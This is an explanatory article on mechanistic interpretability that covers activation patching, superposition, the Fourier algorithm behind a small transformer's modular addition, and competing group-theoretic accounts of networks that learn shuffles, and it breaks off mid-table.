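# Does Interpreting Neural Networks Require Specialised Mathematics, and Does It Scale?

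## What does interpreting a neural network involve?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers study the network's internal numbers, propose an account of what some part of it does, and test the account by changing that part and watching the output. This work is needed because nobody writes down the rules that a network follows. Engineers design a training process, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the network's answers. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the engineers do not understand the resulting mechanisms.

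Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who in *Zoom In* traced individual neurons and their connections in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach to toy transformers of two layers or fewer. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and the paper compares interpreting them to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The most complete explanations still concern very small networks, and some of these explanations needed Fourier analysis or group theory. These results raise the separate questions of whether the work requires such mathematics and whether anyone can do it on a model with billions of weights.

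### One sentence through a transformer

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent language model continues with "Rome".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in a large table. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. The prompt has four positions and so four running vectors, each with hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

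Each layer of the transformer then makes two additions to the stream:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The *attention heads* work first, each moving information from one position in the text to another. At the position of "in", a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds to the stream a blend of information from those positions, weighted by these proportions. Nearly all of the blend might come from "Colosseum", for example. One set of numbers in the head determines where the information comes from, and another determines what the head copies.

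The *MLP layer* comes next and processes each position separately, through a layer of *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own list of multipliers, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum to get its *activation*. A common choice of function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, has 96 layers.

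After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "in" into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. "Rome" should get the highest probability.

The multipliers and tables described above are the *weights*. Training sets them, and they are the same for every prompt. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes for a particular input, so a different prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", produces different activations.

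### Features and circuits

Researchers can know all of a network's arithmetic without knowing what it is for. They want to identify which numbers represent a property of the input, such as being a landmark. A property that the network represents is usually called a *feature*. In InceptionV1, for example, some neurons have high activations when an image contains a curve at a particular angle. A feature can also be spread across many neurons, and researchers often take it to be a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions across those neurons. The field has no agreed formal definition of a feature, which is a problem for anyone trying to count how many a network has.

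Many neurons are inconvenient units of analysis because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that this quickly makes connections between neurons hard to analyse. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

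The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they occurred rarely, it stored more than two. Five directions spread evenly around a circle are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature also picks up about 31% of the strength of either neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31). This interference seldom does harm if the two features are seldom present together, and the non-linear function can filter out much of what remains. It is harder to establish whether large models work this way.

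A *circuit* is a set of parts and the connections between them that carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, a car detector takes its input from features for windows and wheels. Its weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of the image patch and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This observation led Olah's team to the idea of superposition.

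### Ablation and patching

If a researcher suspects that the activations at some layer hold the location of the Colosseum, they can check with little compute by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. If the probe can tell Roman landmarks from Parisian ones, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), puts this as "decodability is not causality". Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer removes it, so the stream can hold much information that plays no part in choosing the next word. A probe can also fit a coincidence in its training data, because the activations have thousands of dimensions.

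To learn what a part of the network causes, researchers have to change it. *Ablation* removes the part's activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If "Rome" then becomes less likely, the part mattered in some way. But the activations in this example encode that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence asks for a place. Ablation may remove all of this information at once. It can also put the network in a state that no real text would produce, where its behaviour is poor evidence of how it normally works.

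*Patching* is more selective, because it replaces a part's activation with one from another input. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" repeatedly, each time overwriting a different part's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark is in the prompt. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test controls for everything else. Patching in activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify the parts that track the language.

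In a 2022 variant, Meng and colleagues scrambled the name in "The Space Needle is in downtown" and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". The largest effects came from MLP layers at the landmark's name, which seemed to retrieve the fact, and from attention in later layers, which carried it to the end of the sentence.

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting a wrong activation into a good run tests whether a part is *necessary* for the answer, while putting a good activation into a wrong run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" when both words are present. Corrupting the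 head, the neuron or either word prevents the correct answer, so the necessity test finds the whole circuit. The sufficiency test, starting from random words, finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone still leaves the wrong word where "Peace" should be.

If two parts can each do the job alone, breaking either one changes nothing. Something similar happens in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. It completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using certain attention heads to copy the name. When researchers ablate one of these heads, others partly compensate. In one study, they made up about 70% of the original effect, so the ablated part appeared less than a third as important as it was.

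Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that any backup switches on. They had four language models of seven to nine billion weights judge statements true or false, and gradually weakened the main signal instead of deleting it. The contributions they measured from other parts changed roughly in a straight line, with a reliable slope in 68 of 81 cases, whereas a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. In 52 of those 68 cases the slope ran against the signal, so they conclude that these parts counteract the signal all the time and do so less when it is weakened. The result rests mainly on one task and on parts chosen for their link to words like "true" and "false". Whether the parts are backups or constantly counteract the signal, a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant.

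Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum will miss any part of the network that makes the answer a city. Its results apply only to the kind of prompt tested. They can also depend on the choice of measure, because raising a logit by 2 may raise a word's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that variations in method and measure could lead to different interpretations. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer to measure the difference between two logits, here "Rome" minus "Paris".

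### From one part to a whole network

These tests can support claims of very different strength. The weakest claims describe only part of a network, for example that a certain neuron detects curves at a certain angle. Such claims can still be very well supported. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence for their curve detectors, including rotated images and a version of the detector with weights they had set by hand. But their claim covers only a few neurons and doesn't explain how the network tells one breed of dog from another.

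A stronger result explains one behaviour by identifying the parts and connections that produce it on some class of inputs, as in the account of how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary". Such an explanation can still cover less than it appears to. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task but match it poorly on individual examples.

The strongest result would account for the whole network on every possible input. Researchers have come close to this only with very small networks, such as one trained to do modular addition. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, claims about a model's overall behaviour could eventually be broken down into claims about circuits. How much understanding is needed depends on the purpose. Watching for one kind of bad behaviour may require understanding only a few parts, whereas proving that a model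 will never misbehave would require understanding far more.

People may also need different knowledge depending on whether they produce, check or use an explanation. To produce one, they divide the network into parts and guess what each part does, and the right guess may involve unfamiliar ideas. For example, the modular-addition network used a Fourier method that researchers recognised only in retrospect.

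Checking starts with an existing hypothesis. The checker derives a prediction from it, for instance that the network will work much as before if the curve detector is replaced with a hand-built one, and then tests that prediction. This may take less invention than forming the hypothesis, but it takes a good deal of scepticism. The checker wants a *faithful* explanation, one that matches what the network computes and does not merely predict its answers. Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list several convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false.

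A user, such as an auditor who relies on an internal warning signal, may not need to understand the full mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues think that even a shallow, correlational description could be useful for flagging a model for closer inspection. But the user does need to know how often the signal fails and on what inputs.

### What "it scales" can mean

People who say that interpretability scales, or that it doesn't, may mean any of three things by "scales". One is that a method can run on a large model. Patching easily scales in this sense, because it requires only reading and overwriting activations, and the procedure doesn't depend on the model's size.

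The compute needed for patching also grows in proportion to the number of parts tested, because each patch needs its own run of the model. Patching the MLP output at each of 96 layers, at one position, takes 96 runs. If the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions and each layer has four times as many neurons, patching every neuron at that position takes nearly four million. Researchers therefore use *attribution patching*, which estimates the effects of all the patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how small changes in each number would affect the result. The estimate treats the network as if it were linear near its current state. It can be wrong where the network is not linear, so researchers usually use it to shortlist parts and then patch the promising ones properly.

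The third claim is that the explanations stay accurate as models grow, which may not hold even when a method can run on a large model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied a *sparse autoencoder* to GPT-4. This is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, which in this case had 16 million. When the rewritten activations replaced the originals, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. OpenAI could afford to run the method on GPT-4, but the features it produced left out much of what GPT-4 computes.

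## How was a small network that does modular addition reverse-engineered?

The standard example of a far more complete explanation is that of a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that it does this using trigonometry.

Modular addition works like a twelve-hour clock, where the count starts again after twelve. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

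The network reads three tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. At the equals sign, it produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and its single layer has four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. The input represents each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it doesn't indicate that 6 comes after 5, or that 0 comes after 112.

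There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda's team trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. They also used *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks all the weights during training, so only weights that keep reducing the error stay large.

The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but it did badly on unseen pairs until around 10,000 epochs, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers at OpenAI had reported this delayed improvement in other networks in 2022 and named it *grokking*. Memorising the training pairs would not have let the network answer the unseen ones, so by the end it must have learned some general rule.

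### Adding by rotation

The network represents each number as a point on a circle. At frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next covers *k*/113 of a full turn, so the number *n* sits at the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. After 113 steps the point has made exactly *k* turns and is back at the start, so the network needs no separate rule for "modulo 113". The point's two coordinates are cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*).

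Getting these coordinates is easy, because training can write any values into the network's lookup table of starting vectors, including cos(*wn*) and sin(*wn*).

Next the network has to add the two angles. It has only their coordinates, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

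This is the hard step because the network must multiply one activation by another, which takes a non-linear operation. Networks can easily multiply activations by fixed weights and add up the results. The attention heads and the MLP layer together multiply the activations.

Finally, the network scores every candidate answer *c* with a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*)

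For each candidate *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers that the output weights can hold, so this step is an ordinary weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because *a*+*b*−*c* then corresponds to a whole number of turns. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

A smaller case can be done by hand. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which should give 2, at frequency 1. Each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.2225 and sine −0.9749. The number 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.9010 and sine −0.4339. The first two identities give

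cosine of the sum = (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = 0.2005 − 0.4230 = −0.2225

sine of the sum = (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749

These are the coordinates of a point at 102.9 degrees, two steps around the circle. The third identity then gives the scores:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

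The highest score belongs to 2. At no point does the calculation produce the number 9 and subtract 7 from it.

### Why one frequency is not enough

Modulo 7, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. Modulo 113, the points are much closer together. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), so the margin is only about 0.0015. Choosing a different frequency doesn't help. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high or too low is 112/113 of a turn away from the right one, so it also scores cos(2π/113). Because 113 is prime, every frequency has a pair of wrong answers that score this high.

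But the wrong answers that score nearly as high as the right one differ between frequencies. At frequency 35, an answer 8 away from the right one is almost exactly half a turn out and scores −0.990, so adding the two waves puts its total well below that of the right answer.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5. The best wrong answers are those 16 away from it:

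0.994 + 0.962 + 0.341 + 0.945 − 0.651 = 2.59

The margin is now 2.41. The immediate neighbours, which scored closest to the correct answer at frequency 1, now score about −1.97. In the real network, frequencies 42 and 52 have about 1.5 times the weight of the others, but this hardly changes the relative margin.

A network can also widen a small margin by scaling up its weights. To put the right answer 10 logits ahead, it would have to multiply the wave by about 6,500 if it used only one, or each wave by about 4 if it used all five. Weight decay penalises large weights, which may be why the network uses several frequencies.

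### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that the network works this way. First, its numbers are periodic throughout. The lookup table makes significant use of only six of the 56 distinct frequencies available at modulus 113. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Across all 12,769 pairs of inputs, the logits consist almost entirely of 20 wave patterns, four for each of the five frequencies.

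Periodicity alone would be weak evidence, because the network might not use it. For example, later parts of the network make little use of the lookup table's sixth frequency.

The second line of evidence comes from the output weights. Multiplying the network's last two matrices gives a table of how strongly each of the 512 neurons affects each of the 113 logits. This table has approximately *rank 10*, meaning that it can be closely rebuilt from ten patterns. These patterns are a cosine and a sine of *c* for each of the five frequencies, and the rebuilt table differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size.

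Each pattern is paired with a direction in the space of MLP activations. If the algorithm is right, reading the activations along these directions should give cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)). A single wave of the predicted form accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in each reading. For frequency 14, for example, the cosine reading was about

44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

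which is the first identity multiplied by about 44. This is stronger evidence than periodicity, because the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they very nearly are.

The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the neuron's variation. Each group of neurons that share a frequency affects the logits only through waves of that frequency.

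The fourth line of evidence comes from ablation, in which the team removed or replaced parts of the computation and measured the *loss*, the error that training minimises. Before ablation, the network's loss corresponds to a probability of about 99.99998% for the right answer. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
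| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

The last row shows that the ten directions are necessary, since the network does worse than random guessing without them. The middle rows show that they are also enough. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

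Oddly, several of the simplified versions beat the original, though the differences are far too small to change any answers. The team took this as confirmation of their explanation, but it also means that the explanation is not an exact copy of the network. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the other 5% makes the network slightly worse at its task. A full explanation of what the network computes would have to cover that 5% too.

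Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. Every network in the study that trained with weight decay and learned to handle unseen pairs also used this algorithm, including those with two layers or other prime moduli. The cosines fit less well in networks trained with a light form of *dropout*, which switches off neurons at random. They accounted for only 71% to 74% of the variation in those networks' logits.

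Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found the same strategy in a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time and has no attention heads. The network used six frequencies, and its output matrix had rank 12, two for each frequency. Accuracy stayed above 99% when any one frequency was removed, but fell to 28% when four were removed and to chance when all six were.

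### What happened during training

Once Nanda's team knew the final algorithm, they could look for early signs of it in copies of the network saved during training. They defined two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies used by the final network remain in its logits, so it falls as the general algorithm becomes able to do the task. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

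The two measures divide training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorises and does not use the five frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, so the algorithm is forming. Accuracy does not reveal this, because the network still gets the training pairs right and the unseen pairs wrong. Performance on unseen pairs suddenly improves only in the last phase, from 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorised answers.

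So the sudden improvement came after a long, gradual change that did not show up in the usual measures of the network's answers. The mechanistic explanation revealed this change, which is the study's best argument that such explanations can be useful.

To calculate these measures, though, a researcher must already know which frequencies the finished network will use. The measures apply to only one task, and the authors say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Grokking also depends on the training set-up. The network generalised immediately when the training set contained 60% or more of the pairs, but failed to generalise within 40,000 epochs when it contained 10% or 20%. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, grokking didn't happen.

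The study also left open why training produces waves. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an answer for a simpler network with no attention, working mostly at modulus 23. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. During training all the frequencies grow, but at different rates, and one increases its lead until it dominates the neuron. It is usually one that started out large and whose input and output waves were already nearly in step. They compare this process to a lottery in which the tickets are the starting weights.

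Their proofs depend on simplifying assumptions, including small starting weights. A later paper, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), shows that a network with one neuron may not settle on a single frequency. So the task alone does not guarantee one frequency per neuron, although that pattern is common.

### Where Fourier analysis was needed

Fourier analysis is the mathematics of splitting a signal into waves. The version used here, the *discrete Fourier transform*, rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. The 113 coefficients of these terms contain the same information as the original list. Rewriting an arbitrary list this way usually gains nothing, because all the coefficients matter. If only a few of them are large, the original list has a periodic structure.

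Tom Lieberum, one of the co-authors, noticed a periodic pattern early in the project. It is easy to see as stripes in a plot of a neuron's activation for every pair of inputs. Nanda's 2022 write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, gives this observation as the reason for using the Fourier transform. Someone who knew no Fourier analysis could have seen the stripes, but might not have known what to do next.

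Describing the algorithm requires sines, cosines and their addition formulas, which many people learn at school. The team used the Fourier transform to identify exactly which waves were present. A plot of one neuron may suggest a frequency of about 42, but the transform shows that the whole network uses five frequencies and how strongly it uses each.

Researchers needed the Fourier transform most when they tested the algorithm, because there was no other obvious way to run the decisive experiments. Ordinary ablation removes a neuron or an attention head, but the important parts of this network are frequencies, each spread over many neurons. To remove frequency 42 from the logits, a researcher must rewrite the logits as a sum of waves, set the coefficients for frequency 42 to zero, and convert back.

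The mathematics is fairly simple. The transform is a change of coordinates, which anyone comfortable with linear algebra can follow and standard software can compute. Realising that it was the right change of coordinates was harder, though Nanda mentions a friend who came up with the algorithm independently.

Nanda has also warned against making too much of the result. In a later review, he says he picked, partly by accident, a problem where interpretability was "unusually easy", with a small model and a clean task. He values the work mainly as proof that reverse-engineering a trained network is possible, and thinks people take too much interest in the Fourier algorithm itself. Numbers in modular addition wrap around, so waves, which repeat, suit it unusually well. Few of a language model's tasks have such a tidy structure.

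### How the MLP layer multiplies

Nanda and colleagues showed that the right products could be read from the MLP activations, but they did not explain the hardest step, which was how the neurons produced those products. A ReLU neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, and neither operation looks like multiplication.

An attention head multiplies the information it copies by a proportion, so if both depend on the input numbers, the result contains products. Two of the four heads formed products this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two mostly strengthened the waves from the lookup table. The MLP layer formed the products at the remaining frequencies.

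Any operation that bends a sum can create products. Squaring is the simplest example, since (*x* + *y*)² contains the term 2*xy*. ReLU has a corner instead of a smooth curve, but it has a similar effect. Nanda's write-up gives this approximation, with *x* and *y* as the two angles:

ReLU(0.5 + cos *x* + cos *y*) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos *x* + 0.695 cos *y* + 0.43 cos *x* cos *y*

The last term is one of the products that the algorithm needs, so a ReLU neuron can produce such a term. This doesn't explain how 512 neurons, each of which also produces unwanted terms, combine to give a clean result. The write-up called the details "highly convoluted".

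He and colleagues tested what the bend in ReLU contributes by training their network with ReLU and then swapping in other functions without further training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with *x*² or the absolute value of *x*, but with *x*³ or plain *x* it fell to about 4%, which is close to random guessing at modulus 23. The functions that worked all treat positive and negative inputs at least partly alike, as squaring does, whereas *x*³ and *x* only reverse the sign of the output when the sign of the input changes.

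Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, gave a fuller account of how the neurons combine. They studied one-layer transformers at modulus 59 whose attention always weights the two numbers equally, which leads to a variant of Nanda's algorithm. Averaging the points at angles *wa* and *wb* on a circle gives a point at angle *w*(*a*+*b*)/2, or in the opposite direction. The MLP layer then has to double this angle to get *w*(*a*+*b*).

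Each neuron in a frequency group receives the same wave, shifted by an amount φ that differs from neuron to neuron. This shift is the neuron's *phase*. The neuron applies ReLU to the wave, and its effect on the logit for *c* follows another wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside a factor that all the neurons share, a neuron with phase φ therefore contributes

ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*wc* + 2φ)

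The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the contributions is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles, as students do in a first calculus course. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its phase setting the position and its weights setting the width. Yip and colleagues calculated the exact area:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

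where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score that the algorithm needs. No single neuron computes it, and the unwanted terms cancel because the phases are spread out. He and colleagues, who found the same doubling of the phase in their own networks, liken the process to a majority vote among biased voters.

The cancellation isn't always complete. In a version of their network that uses squaring, He and colleagues proved that even perfectly spread phases leave two false peaks, at twice each of the input numbers. When the network adds 5 and 4, it also raises the scores for 10 and 8, by half as much as the score for 9. The right answer still scores highest, and larger weights widen its lead.

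The networks Yip's team studied have a weak spot too, when the two input numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because the factor that all the neurons share then shrinks almost to zero. Most neurons also carry a smaller wave at twice their main frequency, and the team showed that this smaller wave helps most in these cases.

To test the account, they compared the sum over neurons with the exact integral for every input. In their main network, the average error was between 3% and 5%, depending on the frequency. They then trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. Errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies these 100 networks used. The account therefore fits most, but not all, of the networks they trained.

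Yip and colleagues also set a stricter test. If the integral really explains the MLP layer, it should be possible to limit the error for all inputs by looking at the weights alone. Running the layer on every possible input and recording the results would also describe it, but would require no understanding of how it works. They obtained guaranteed limits between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real, but these are far above the actual errors of 3% to 5%. They attribute the difference to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors offset one another.

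*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses a network with chosen weights instead of trained ones. It proves that a ReLU network with waves of random phase, and output phases set to match, gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof cannot show that training produces this design.

Yip and colleagues did not analyse Nanda's original network, where attention varies with the input and does some of the multiplying. Their work was also much more mathematical than the original study. They analysed only a single layer of 512 neurons, but they describe their approach as "highly labour intensive" and say it would need automated tools to be of practical use.

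## Does the right mathematics guarantee the right explanation?

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network learns to combine the elements of a mathematical group. Researchers who studied other groups needed more advanced mathematics than sines and cosines. They disagreed about what the networks computed, even though they had access to every weight and every possible input, and mathematicians already understood the task thoroughly.

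### Groups, shuffles and matrices

Three cards in a row, A, B and C, can be shuffled in six ways, including leaving them alone. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same effect as one of the six, and every shuffle can be undone by one of the six. A set whose elements combine like this is a *group*. The order can matter. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA, while the same swaps in the opposite order give ACB and then CAB. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113, where the order makes no difference.

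A *group representation* writes each element as a matrix, so that combining elements becomes multiplying matrices. For the cards, each matrix can be a grid of zeros with a single 1 in every row, which marks the card that moves into that place. Here the swap of the last two cards multiplies the swap of the first two, which acts first:

```
1 0 0     0 1 0     0 1 0
0 0 1  ×  1 0 0  =  0 0 1
0 1 0     0 0 1     1 0 0
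```

The result is the matrix that turns ABC into BCA. A matrix's *trace* is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. Here, the trace counts the cards that stay put, so it is 3 when nothing moves, 1 for a swap and 0 for the product above.

These matrices are slightly larger than they need to be. Shuffling numbered cards doesn't change their total, so one part of each matrix does nothing. Removing that part leaves 2×2 matrices that can't be reduced any further, which form an *irreducible* representation. Every finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations. For modular addition, they correspond to the frequencies of the Fourier algorithm. For shuffles of five objects, the same procedure leaves 4×4 matrices, known as the standard representation.

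### The case for matrix multiplication

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks combine group elements by multiplying such matrices. The project began when Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw a connection between representation theory and shuffles of five objects. The 120 possible shuffles form a group called S5, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. The network had a lookup table for each of its two inputs, one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention.

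In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for the inputs *a* and *b*, and its neurons multiply them to get the matrix for the combined shuffle *ab*. To score a candidate answer *c*, it multiplies this matrix by the one that undoes *c* and takes the trace. If *c* is right, the two matrices cancel, nothing moves, and the trace is as high as possible. Apart from a constant, the score under the standard representation is the number of the five objects that *c* puts in the right place, so the right answer scores 5 and an answer one swap away scores 3.

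For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)). This is twice the score from the Fourier algorithm, so the earlier result looked like a special case of a more general method.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Traces from two representations, the standard representation and the *sign*, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. The sign is 1 or −1, depending on whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The lookup tables had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4×4 matrix and one for the sign. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the standard matrix for *ab* almost perfectly from the neurons' activations. Removing that matrix's directions from the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

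But the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers, is the only one for which they worked out how ReLU neurons multiply. For the standard representation, they showed that the inputs and the product were both present but did not explain how the neurons compute the product from the inputs.

They also tested whether networks trained on the same task learn the same things, a hypothesis known as *universality*. If so, lessons from small networks should carry over to large ones. Across seven groups and two architectures, every network seemed to use the matrix algorithm, but the choice of representations varied with the random starting weights. In 50 runs on S5, most networks learned two representations and some learned more. The team had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, yet the standard representation appeared much more often than another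 of the same size. They concluded that the general method was universal, although the particular features varied between networks.

### The case for cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for S5 and for S6, the group of 720 shuffles of six objects. Contrary to Nanda's earlier conclusion, they found no matrix multiplication, except for the sign, which records whether a shuffle is even or odd.

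Their explanation depends on sorting shuffles into bins. Sorting the six shuffles of A, B and C by where A goes gives three bins of two. The bin in which A stays in place is a *subgroup*, a smaller group inside the larger one, because combining two shuffles that keep A in place gives another that does too. The three bins are the *cosets* of this subgroup. Sorting by the starting position of the card that ends up third also gives cosets.

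Suppose a neuron tests whether two shuffles together move card A to third place. The first shuffle contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the neuron's total, depending on whether it sends A to first, second or third place. The second contributes −1, 0 or +1, depending on whether the card it moves into third place comes from first, second or third. The two numbers cancel only if the two places are the same, which means that A finishes third.

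The earlier example gives 0 + 0. The first swap moves A to second place and the second moves it to third, giving BCA. With the swaps in the opposite order, the total is 1 + 1 = 2, and A finishes second.

A ReLU neuron outputs its total only when that total is positive, so one neuron is active in only some of the cases where A does not finish third. A second neuron with the opposite signs is active in the rest, and together they raise the scores of answers that put A in another place. With five objects there are 25 such tests, one for each object and place, and their combined results identify a single shuffle.

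Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks and searched for the subgroup that best fitted each neuron. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so they could try them all. Over 99.2% of the neurons fitted the cosets of some subgroup at least partly, and most of these had almost exactly the same input value throughout each coset. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, deleting the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged. The team then changed the S5 networks in ways that should either break or spare a coset circuit:

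| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the two lookup tables | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 22.4 |
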